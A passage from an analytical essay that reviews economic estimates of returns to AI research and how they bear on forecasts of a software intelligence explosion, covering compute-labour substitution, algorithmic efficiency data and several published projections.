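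Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models, but think 8 months is too slow because it covers only pre-training. Developers also improve models afterwards through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. A study they cite found that a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular domain as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times the compute.

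Eth and Davidson also consider the price of running a language model of a given quality, which has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. This probably overstates the pace of algorithmic progress, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. They therefore settle on a doubling time of about 6 months, between the two estimates, or a fourfold gain every year.

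If the number of researchers doubled every year, r would be 1.5 with a doubling time of 8 months, 2 with 6 months and 3 with 4 months, all above one. But r would be 0.86 with a doubling time of 14 months, the slow end of Epoch AI's interval. If the number of researchers tripled every year, even a doubling time of 8 months would give an r of only 0.95. Their conclusion about what is likely is reasonable, but it depends on research effort having grown more slowly than some of the laboratory figures suggest.

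Measures of efficiency also leave out new capabilities. Eth and Davidson argue that these have mattered more than doing old tasks with less compute, so overall software progress must be at least as fast as efficiency growth. They don't add the two because a laboratory can use the same improvement either to reduce the compute a model needs or to make the model better, so adding them would count it twice.

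Another problem is whether to measure the compute needed to train a model or to run it. The number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run them, but most of the measurements concern training. Suppose a better algorithm achieves the same performance with a model half the size. Running the model takes half as much compute, but training it takes only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs only half as much data. If all progress were like this, training efficiency would double twice as often as running efficiency, and an r of 1.6 based on training would be only 0.8 for running.

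Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly the same rate, since some techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how different kinds of improvement balance out, and whether r is above one can depend on it.

In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's report draw heavily on the 2024 Epoch AI estimates. GATE uses them too. Agreement among the three forecasts about r is therefore weak evidence, because an error in the original author counts would affect all of them.

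### Inputs that rise together

Staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially, so it is hard to tell which caused which. Eth and Davidson note that the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled about every six months since around 2010, which matches their estimate for software. In a LessWrong discussion of their report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a commenter points out that software and hardware have also improved at similar rates in other fields, both before and after the rise of deep learning, and takes this as evidence that the two need each other. If so, the progress attributed to researchers in the table's labour rows could not have happened without more chips.

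Even with a single input, smooth growth makes lambda and beta hard to estimate separately. Erdil and colleagues show this with the US data from Bloom and colleagues, in which the number of researchers and the level of technology rise together, with a correlation of 0.974. For separating lambda from beta, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but without lambda the first few years after automation remain hard to predict.

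The US data don't establish that the number of researchers matters. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at the usual standard of evidence, the hypothesis that lambda is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that technology advances at the same pace however much research people do. If lambda were zero, dividing the growth of technology by the growth of research would be as meaningless as dividing it by the growth of any other rising series. It would be strange if research had no effect on technology, and Erdil and colleagues accept that one may have independent reasons to believe it has an effect, but that belief would then rest on those reasons rather than on the data.

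For Stockfish, the same statistical test does suggest that more testing speeds up progress, with a p-value of 0.004. Few other fields have good enough data to repeat the analysis. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of software progress as uncommon.

Causation may also run from progress to research. People work on problems that look promising, and AI laboratories hire more staff and buy more chips when their models improve. Economists usually deal with this by finding an event that changed the amount of research for reasons unrelated to progress, and checking whether progress changed too. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event in computer chess and found none that they trusted. In AI, a sudden shortage of chips that affected some laboratories more than others might work, as long as the shortage was unrelated to how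 promising their research was.

### Short series and mismatched dates

Because its research effort grows faster, AI research should approach a balanced growth path much sooner than the economy does, which makes it easier to forecast. If research staff doubles every year and lambda is one, about half of any small gap between the current growth rate and the balanced rate closes within a year. With the lambda of 0.39 from Stockfish, closing half the gap takes about two and a half years. In an economy whose research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, it takes 17 years even with a lambda of one.

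The available data series are barely long enough to estimate these returns. The figures for laboratory staff cover only two or three years, and the work changed a great deal in that time. Jones's equation has three unknowns (lambda, beta and the productivity of research), and Erdil and colleagues point out that estimating all three requires measurements of efficiency on at least four dates, or more to allow for random variation.

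The periods also don't match. The 8-month doubling time for language models comes from data for 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures start in 2022. Research labour must have grown more slowly than the recent rate for much of the earlier period, because a team of ten people in 2012 would have had about 20,000 members by 2023 if it had doubled every year, and almost 1.8 million if it had tripled every year. If efficiency nonetheless improved steadily, either staff growth had less to do with progress than the ratio implies, or the recent hiring has not yet had its full effect.

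The hundredfold rise in coding inference makes the mismatch worse. A forecaster who combines efficiency data from before 2024 with research input from 2026 will probably underestimate r, because she counts a large new input but none of the progress it may produce. Using older data for both avoids this error, but the estimate then applies to research that humans did mostly by themselves.

### Counting researchers

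Staff figures include salespeople, lawyers and other employees who do no research. If a laboratory starts with 200 employees, half of them researchers, and doubles its staff every year, it has 800 employees after two years. If only a quarter of those do research, the number of researchers has grown from 100 to 200, or by 41 per cent a year. With efficiency tripling every year, r is 3.2 when calculated from the number of researchers, but 1.6 when calculated from total staff. If the laboratory had instead hired mostly researchers, total staff would understate the growth of research labour and the estimate of r would be too high.

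Staff figures also leave out the outsiders whose papers and code the laboratories use. Eth and Davidson estimate from conference attendance that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of AI software research, though most don't work on the most advanced models. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow count that covers only the leading teams often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base.

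If researchers inside the laboratories double every year, those outside grow by 20 per cent, and outsiders have half the weight in producing new methods, then research labour grows by about 55 per cent a year and r is 2.5. If outsiders have no weight, r is 1.6. A broad count is also flawed, because it gives someone who applies old methods to a new problem the same weight as someone who invents a new method.

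Counting published papers or their authors, as Erdil and colleagues did, can undercount research at the largest laboratories, which need not publish their best work. It also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Erdil and colleagues mention that Bloom and colleagues dropped the price of lighting from their case studies for a similar reason. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to count the research behind all of them.

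### Spending without a price index

Measuring research input by total spending would avoid counting people and chips separately, but no standard price index fits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues also found no time series of laboratories' total research spending, only estimates of a few companies' compute spending.

Suppose a laboratory's spending triples in a year, with a third going on salaries and the rest on compute. Wages rise by 10 per cent and the price of compute falls by 30 per cent. The average price, weighted by spending, falls by about 19 per cent, so research input grows by a factor of 3.7. If efficiency also triples that year, r is 0.84. Dividing spending by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues do for the economy, would give research input that grew only 2.7-fold and an r of 1.1. In this example, the choice of price index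 moves r from below the threshold to above it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their total research spending and their own price index. This would be a considerable improvement and need not reveal technical secrets. Forecasters would still have to decide how well the price of chips measures their usefulness for research, since a laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. If the compute needed for each useful experiment doubles every year, a laboratory that doubles its compute every year can only run the same number of experiments.

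## Putting researchers and compute into one equation

AI researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and chips are useful only when someone decides what to run on them. An equation that includes only researchers implies that a laboratory could work a hundred times faster by hiring, even if the new staff all had to wait for the same machines, while one that includes only compute implies that the laboratory could dismiss its researchers without slowing its progress.

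The usual repair keeps Jones's equation but replaces the number of researchers with *research effort*, F, which combines both inputs:

dA/dt = δ × F^λ × A^(1−β)

The simplest way to combine them is the *Cobb-Douglas* form:

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If γ is two thirds, one per cent more compute raises research effort by two thirds of a per cent, and one per cent more labour raises it by one third of a per cent, regardless of how much of either the laboratory already has.

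That last property may be wrong. If a laboratory has far more researchers than its chips can keep busy, another researcher may add almost nothing. The *constant-elasticity* form allows for this:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. When σ is one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and either can largely replace the other. When it is below one, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research effort.

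The table shows how many times research effort rises if labour grows and compute stays fixed. Labour's weight is one third at the start.

| Substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 1.30 | 3.0 | 16 | 1,156 | none |
| Unit (σ = 1) | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 22 | none |
| Poor (σ = 0.5) | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

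A hundredfold increase in labour therefore raises research effort 16-fold, 4.6-fold or by half. If lambda is one, the pace of progress at first rises by the same factor. In the last row, the first tenfold increase in labour brings research effort most of the way to its ceiling, and a further thousandfold increase adds almost nothing. Tadepalli warns that a model without experimental compute can't represent this kind of bottleneck.

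### What a laboratory's budget reveals

The earlier estimates of r weighted each input by its share of spending, which is correct if the laboratory minimises its costs. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year on researchers and $200 million on experimental compute would have weights of one-third and two-thirds. If the last dollar spent on compute added more to research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could get more research for the same money by moving a dollar from salaries to compute. At the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on each input must therefore add the same amount to research.

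One per cent more researchers costs $1 million and one per cent more compute costs $2 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much research effort as the extra researchers. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two additions together must raise it by one per cent. Researchers then have a weight of one third and compute has a weight of two thirds, the same as their shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues derive this rule for any number of inputs. They note that the doubling assumption doesn't restrict the model, because lambda can account for any gain or loss from making the whole laboratory bigger.

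With these weights, the growth of research effort is the spending-weighted average used earlier. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill apply it to OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their growth rates amount to compute spending that rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff that rose about 2.3-fold, or 1.88 and 1.23 doublings. With a one-third labour share, research effort doubled

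(2/3 × 1.88) + (1/3 × 1.23) = 1.66 times a year

Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which is 1.59 doublings, so r is about 0.96. The compute figure is in dollars, so if chips got cheaper, compute grew faster than that figure and r is lower.

The labour share is itself uncertain. Whitfill cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour's share 41 per cent. Using this share raises r only slightly, to 0.99, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. The share matters more when the stock of chips is fixed. Under Cobb-Douglas with a one-third share, 1 per cent more labour then adds only a third of a per cent to research input. The relevant number is therefore r times labour's share, which is 0.32 with a one-third share and 0.41 with the larger one. Ho and Whitfill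 make the same correction to all their estimates of r, some of which are well above one, and every corrected estimate is below one.

Real laboratories don't adjust their budgets instantly. They may want more researchers than they can recruit and train in a year, or have signed contracts for chips long before they need them. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending is still informative because it reflects what managers believe each input is worth.

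A more serious limitation is that a budget gives the weights only at the current mix of inputs. All three rows of the table are consistent with the same budget today, but after a hundredfold increase in labour, labour's weight would rise from a third to 83 per cent under easy substitution and fall to 0.5 per cent under poor substitution.

### Two estimates that include capital

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses the spending rule to explain several decades of AI research in the United States. It combines the country's stock of computing power with the number of people in relevant occupations in a Cobb-Douglas equation. Compute's weight is 0.2, because payroll takes about 80 per cent of the value that US research organisations add. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, so at that weight it contributes one doubling of output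 every ten years, which is about how often AI papers and patents doubled.

Douglas and Verstyuk fit only the overall level of the curve to the data and take the weight from elsewhere. The result is decent evidence against the idea that research output rises in proportion to compute, but it is not evidence about σ either way. It also fits AI benchmark performance less well, since their index of benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years. They suspect AI's share of all computing rose. Nvidia's revenue, for example, went from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

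Payroll's share of spending at research organisations in general is also a poor guide to its share at an AI laboratory. Under Cobb-Douglas, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort 40-fold if the labour weight were 0.8, compared with 4.6-fold if it were one third.

Besiroglu and colleagues study AI research itself, using data on the compute and performance of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They use a neural network to estimate each team's skill from its members' publications. They conclude that a competitive firm doing deep learning research would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research, where equipment accounts for between 3 and 20 per cent of spending.

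Comparing many models with different teams and different amounts of compute gives more information about the weights than a smooth national trend does. But a model trained with more compute usually performs better even if its designers had no new ideas, so some of the apparent effect of compute on research may just reflect scale. Besiroglu and colleagues also try several elasticities of substitution and find that their conclusion holds, which supports the conclusion but doesn't show which elasticity is right.

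### Whitfill and Wu's two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of σ for leading AI laboratories. Its data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes fewer than thirty observations, each for one firm in one year.

They use the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. Suppose its relative price halves. If σ is 2, a laboratory quadruples its compute per researcher, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 1, it doubles its compute per researcher and the shares stay the same. If σ is 0.5, it adds only 41 per cent, and compute's share falls. So Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from

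ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each firm, in case some firms always use more compute than others.

This gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes. If labour has a weight of one-third, increasing it a hundredfold with the stock of chips fixed would raise research effort about 20-fold.

Their second version assumes that larger models need larger experiments. It replaces compute with the number of *frontier experiments* a firm can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

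The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute got cheaper and laboratories shifted spending towards it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. Frontier experiments got more expensive, because the training runs that determine their size grew faster than the price of compute fell. Laboratories still shifted spending towards these experiments, as one would expect if labour could not replace them.

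Whitfill and Wu tried several variations:

| Variation | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the left-hand column is below one, so the finding of easy substitution depends on how the price of compute is measured.

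The frontier estimate has a different problem. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would not change either estimate of σ. But any constant fraction means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier regression, so the regression's very close fit (it explains 98 per cent of the variation) is largely automatic.

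Whitfill and Wu see merit in each version. The first has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The disagreement raises the factual question of whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

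### Replies to the compute bottleneck

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, sceptics of a software intelligence explosion borrowed values of σ from other industries. A common choice is 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from the non-profit institute Forethought, calculates that if labour and compute have equal weights, a value of about 0.7 would limit AI progress to six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a laboratory had. With a labour weight of one third, the limit would be below three times. The note argues that σ is probably higher in AI research.

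One argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Eth and Davidson make a similar point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, noting that past algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If such improvements continued, both inputs to research would grow on a fixed stock of chips, and compute might never become a bottleneck.

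This reply would also lower Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ, which was 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute raises compute per researcher sixfold. If algorithms also became twice as efficient over the same period, the effective price of an experiment fell to a quarter and experiments per researcher rose 12-fold, which implies a σ of about 1.8. Better algorithms therefore weaken the bottleneck, but they also weaken the evidence that labour can easily replace compute.

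The reply doesn't work if experiments must be close in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make the experiment and the full training run more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this if it stopped making its models more capable and used better algorithms only to make them cheaper, at least for a while.

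Forethought answers that small experiments may be enough. Researchers could test an idea on models that use a shrinking fraction of the laboratory's compute and extrapolate from the results. Forethought also argues that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, unless researchers also became better at learning from small experiments, which would itself support relying on them.

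Other replies concern the use of economic estimates in general. Most of these estimates measure how firms respond within a year or so. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might find such methods in days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many factors of ten. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best.

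Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, partly because lower values imply speed limits that it finds implausible. It considers the difference within this range minor until labour has grown roughly 100,000-fold. But the formula suggests that the difference matters earlier. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about tenfold at the bottom of the range and 32-fold at the top. Reducing labour's weight from one half to one third lowers the speed limit at the bottom of the range from 32-fold to less than eightfold. Forethought considers even a tenfold limit implausible, so at the bottom of the range its intuition about speed limits is incompatible with a two-thirds weight on compute.

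### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if the benefits of the best ideas are measurable at small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible.

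Gundlach and colleagues first trained small models and swapped individual components for older versions. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, so the innovations partly duplicate each other's benefits. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale.

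They then compared the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which has since replaced it. They tested both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used by 2023, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold.

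A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold gain at the same scale. Together, the two gains account for 88 per cent, measured in doublings, of the 3,360-fold progress that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. That total is still well short of 22,000-fold.

A laboratory that had kept its compute at a small, fixed level would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at one such level, efficiency would have improved about 20-fold over the whole period, or 31 per cent a year, whereas it improved about 2.1-fold a year at laboratories that kept scaling up. Some of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress therefore came from using existing algorithms with more compute. That part would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing, however many researchers a laboratory had.

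The estimated size of the effect depends on a long extrapolation from very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues say that better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. Their study also covers innovations only up to 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason at length.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support both sides of the debate about experiments. They warn that some innovations may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment and show their benefits only at scale. The old rule for dividing compute, for example, was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. Yet they detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models that are tiny by current standards. A laboratory that compared several small sizes, instead of testing at one, could have seen it too.

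### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing records has yielded most of what it can, and that experiments are the best way forward. They want to know how much progress comes from better data, because a large share would make an explosion through software alone less likely. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much each achieves, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

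They don't expect this to settle the question. A test at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Existing records might still help in simpler ways, for instance by showing whether most advances come from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few people.

Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at several sizes, which is the closest anyone has come so far to running the proposed scaling tests, though far below frontier scale. They ran no experiments on data, but they report from other people's work that most older web datasets differ by less than a factor of three in training efficiency, while one newer dataset's creators claim a tenfold gain.

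No one seems to have published a randomised trial of compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they would like laboratories to produce, but warned that it would be expensive. They suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

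Such a survey could help estimate the weights, but it would reveal little about σ. With a one-third labour weight, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 20 per cent under poor substitution, 26 per cent under unit substitution and 30 per cent under easy substitution, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell the three cases apart. A trial with AI labour could increase labour a hundredfold on the same chips, which would raise research effort 1.5-fold, 4.6-fold or 16-fold respectively. Even a noisy result would distinguish between these, although a short trial might understate what the team could do after reorganising its work around plentiful labour and scarce compute.

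## Forecasting progress once AI does the research

Before automation, a laboratory gets more research labour by hiring. After full automation, it gets more whenever its AI becomes more efficient, because the same chips can then run more copies. If C is the stock of chips that runs the AI researchers, then with suitable units research labour is

L = C × A

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. Putting C × A in place of L gives

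growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only A^(λ−β) changes over time. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above one. The exponent λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r), so r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how quickly.

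*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same condition, but warns that ignoring experiments makes the model too optimistic, while keeping the stock of chips fixed makes it conservative. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), semi-endogenous models generally produce explosive growth if an economy can reinvest its output in more labour. The condition here is stricter because the laboratory can't buy more chips, so only better software adds labour.

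In the linear laboratory-equipment equation, lambda and beta are both one. The exponent is then zero, so the feedback loop produces exponential growth at a constant rate. Any model in which lambda equals beta gives the same result. However, doubling the stock of chips would double the growth rate if lambda is one, but raise it by only 52 per cent if lambda is 0.6.

### Running the same history forward

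The earlier estimates of r all used the same record of progress, with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, and differed only in how fast research input had been growing. The table shows the progress projected from each estimate, with a lambda of 0.6, starting on the day AI takes over the research.

| Assumed growth of past research input | r | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | A after 1 year | A after 3 years | What happens |
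|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, 20 per cent a year | 6 | +41% | 4.9 | – | infinite after 1.8 years |
| Labour, doubling every year | 1.6 | +17% | 3.5 | 370 | infinite after 4.1 years |
| Labour, tripling every year | 1 | none | 3 | 27 | triples every year |
| Compute, 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms multiply experiments | 0.92 | −3.5% | 2.9 | 21 | growth rate halves after 19 doublings |
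| Compute, 3.3-fold a year, and they do not | 0.92 | −36% | 2.3 | 5.8 | growth rate halves after 1.5 doublings |

In the first row, the first doubling of A takes 6.4 months, and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. A therefore becomes infinite after 6.4 ÷ 0.29 months, or about 22, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. In general, the time to infinity is 1 ÷ ((λ − β) × g), where g is the initial growth rate (the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10 a year, in this table).

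After one year, the five forecasts are fairly close, with A between 2.3 and 4.9. After three years, A is 5.8 in the last row, 370 in the second and already infinite in the first. Every row uses the same record of progress, so these differences come entirely from the forecaster's assumptions about past research input and how it will grow.

In the last two rows, chips are the research input. AI researchers add nothing directly, so the loop exists only if better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If they do, the growth rate takes 17.5 years to halve, compared with 17 months if they don't.

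The slower decline in the fourth row also assumes that better algorithms began to multiply the number of experiments only after automation. If they always did, experiments grew 9.9-fold a year before automation (3.3 times 3), not 3.3-fold. Measured against experiments, r is then 0.48, which gives exactly the same path as the last row. The effect could be new if the laboratory stopped making its models more capable. Otherwise, Whitfill and Wu's argument about frontier experiments still applies.

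AI researchers might also get more out of a fixed number of experiments by choosing them better, an effect that a forecast leaves out if it counts only copies. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, considers a laboratory in which AI directs every experiment. It calculates that progress there would sustain itself if the return to researcher quality (a different quantity from r) were above about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers.

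### What the table assumes

The table rests on many simplifications:

- AI takes over all research on a single day, and humans contribute nothing afterwards.
- Progress on that day is as fast as it was before, with A tripling every year. The sudden arrival of many AI researchers causes no initial jump.
- The stock of chips is fixed, and so is the share of it that runs AI researchers.
- Gains in training efficiency, on which most estimates of r are based, reduce the compute needed to run a model by the same factor.
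- Enough copies of an AI can replace any human researcher, however good.
- In the first three rows, research needs no experiments, or at least never runs short of them.
- Past progress was on a balanced growth path, so the ratio of growth rates equals r.
- Both lambda and r stay constant, and efficiency has no upper limit.
- Each improvement adds AI researchers immediately.

The lambda of 0.6 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for any particular value. For a given r, the time to infinity is inversely proportional to lambda. With an r of 1.6, it is 2.5 years if lambda is 1 and 6.3 years if lambda is 0.39, the value estimated for the chess program Stockfish.

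Lambda also limits the effect of a high r. With a lambda of 0.6, A would reach infinity in 1.8 years if r were 6 and in 1.5 years if r were infinite. A forecaster who believes that research labour grew very slowly would therefore make nearly the same forecast whether r is 6 or 60.

When r is close to one, small differences in it matter much more. Tadepalli estimates an r of 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI models, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With the table's other assumptions, an r of 1.07 implies an explosion that takes 23 years. A would have to rise almost 50-million-fold before the growth rate doubled, and efficiency might well reach a limit first. Tadepalli's own model doesn't assume full automation and adds a second condition, that AI learns to do new research tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading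 this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

### A faster start and an upper limit

The assumption that progress starts at its old speed is probably the least realistic one in the table. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They treat the number of copies and their speed differently because extra copies duplicate each other's work, while faster thinking does not.

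With a lambda of 0.6 and a weight of one half on labour, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. If they also think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speedup is 15, but it would be only about 6 with the one-third labour weight that laboratory budgets suggest. Davidson and Houlden derive estimates of 10 to 28 from surveys of AI researchers. They settle on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

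A faster start shortens all the times in the table by the same factor but doesn't change the number of doublings. If progress starts eight times as fast, an r of 1.6 leads to infinity after six months instead of four years.

It also makes an r below one less reassuring. Suppose r is 0.8, lambda is 0.6 and progress starts eight times as fast as before automation. Growth slows from the first day, but A still rises about 270-fold in the first year, which would have taken five years at the old rate. At the end of that year, progress is still three and a half times as fast as it was before automation.

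Davidson and Houlden also add an upper limit on efficiency, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. They estimate that the first fully automated laboratory would be 6 to 16 factors of ten below that limit. The first 2 to 6 of these would bring AI training to the efficiency of human learning, and the rest would come from improving on the brain, for example with better training data. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

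In their simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Their median starting value is 1.2, the result of five successive adjustments that at one stage take it as high as 4. From 1.2, r drops below one after a sixth of the available doublings, so in the median case progress speeds up at first, then slows down long before it reaches the limit.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and chips combined. They assume that each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.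 It seems fairly robust that more of their simulations reach three years than ten, because reaching ten requires r to stay high until efficiency is close to a very distant limit.

### Tenfold acceleration in 17 months

The most prominent recent calculation of this kind is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper published in September. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both Davidson and Eth. Hammond, who objected to explosive growth models in 2023, is also an author. The paper uses the same loop to calculate how long the growth rate would take to rise tenfold.

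Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.

To convert doublings into time, Chan and colleagues assume that the first one takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software alone has recently been improving training efficiency. They round 8.5 up to nine and add up the shrinking intervals:

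4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The equation would reach infinity only two months later, because in a model of this form the growth rate is always ten times its starting value once 90% of the time to infinity has passed.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are optimistic. A doubling time of 4.5 months means efficiency rises more than sixfold a year. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same calculation would give 29 months.

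The lambda of 1.40 is harder to accept. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers made each other more productive instead of duplicating work. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, while companies now employ thousands. With a lambda of 1.40, a thousandfold increase would make progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day. Their calculation avoids this result only because it starts from today's pace.

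If we keep their r of about 1.4 but use a lambda of 0.6, growth becomes ten times as fast after 20 doublings of efficiency instead of 8.5, which takes about three years instead of 17 months. Efficiency must then improve a millionfold instead of about 370-fold, so it is much more likely to reach a limit before growth speeds up that much.

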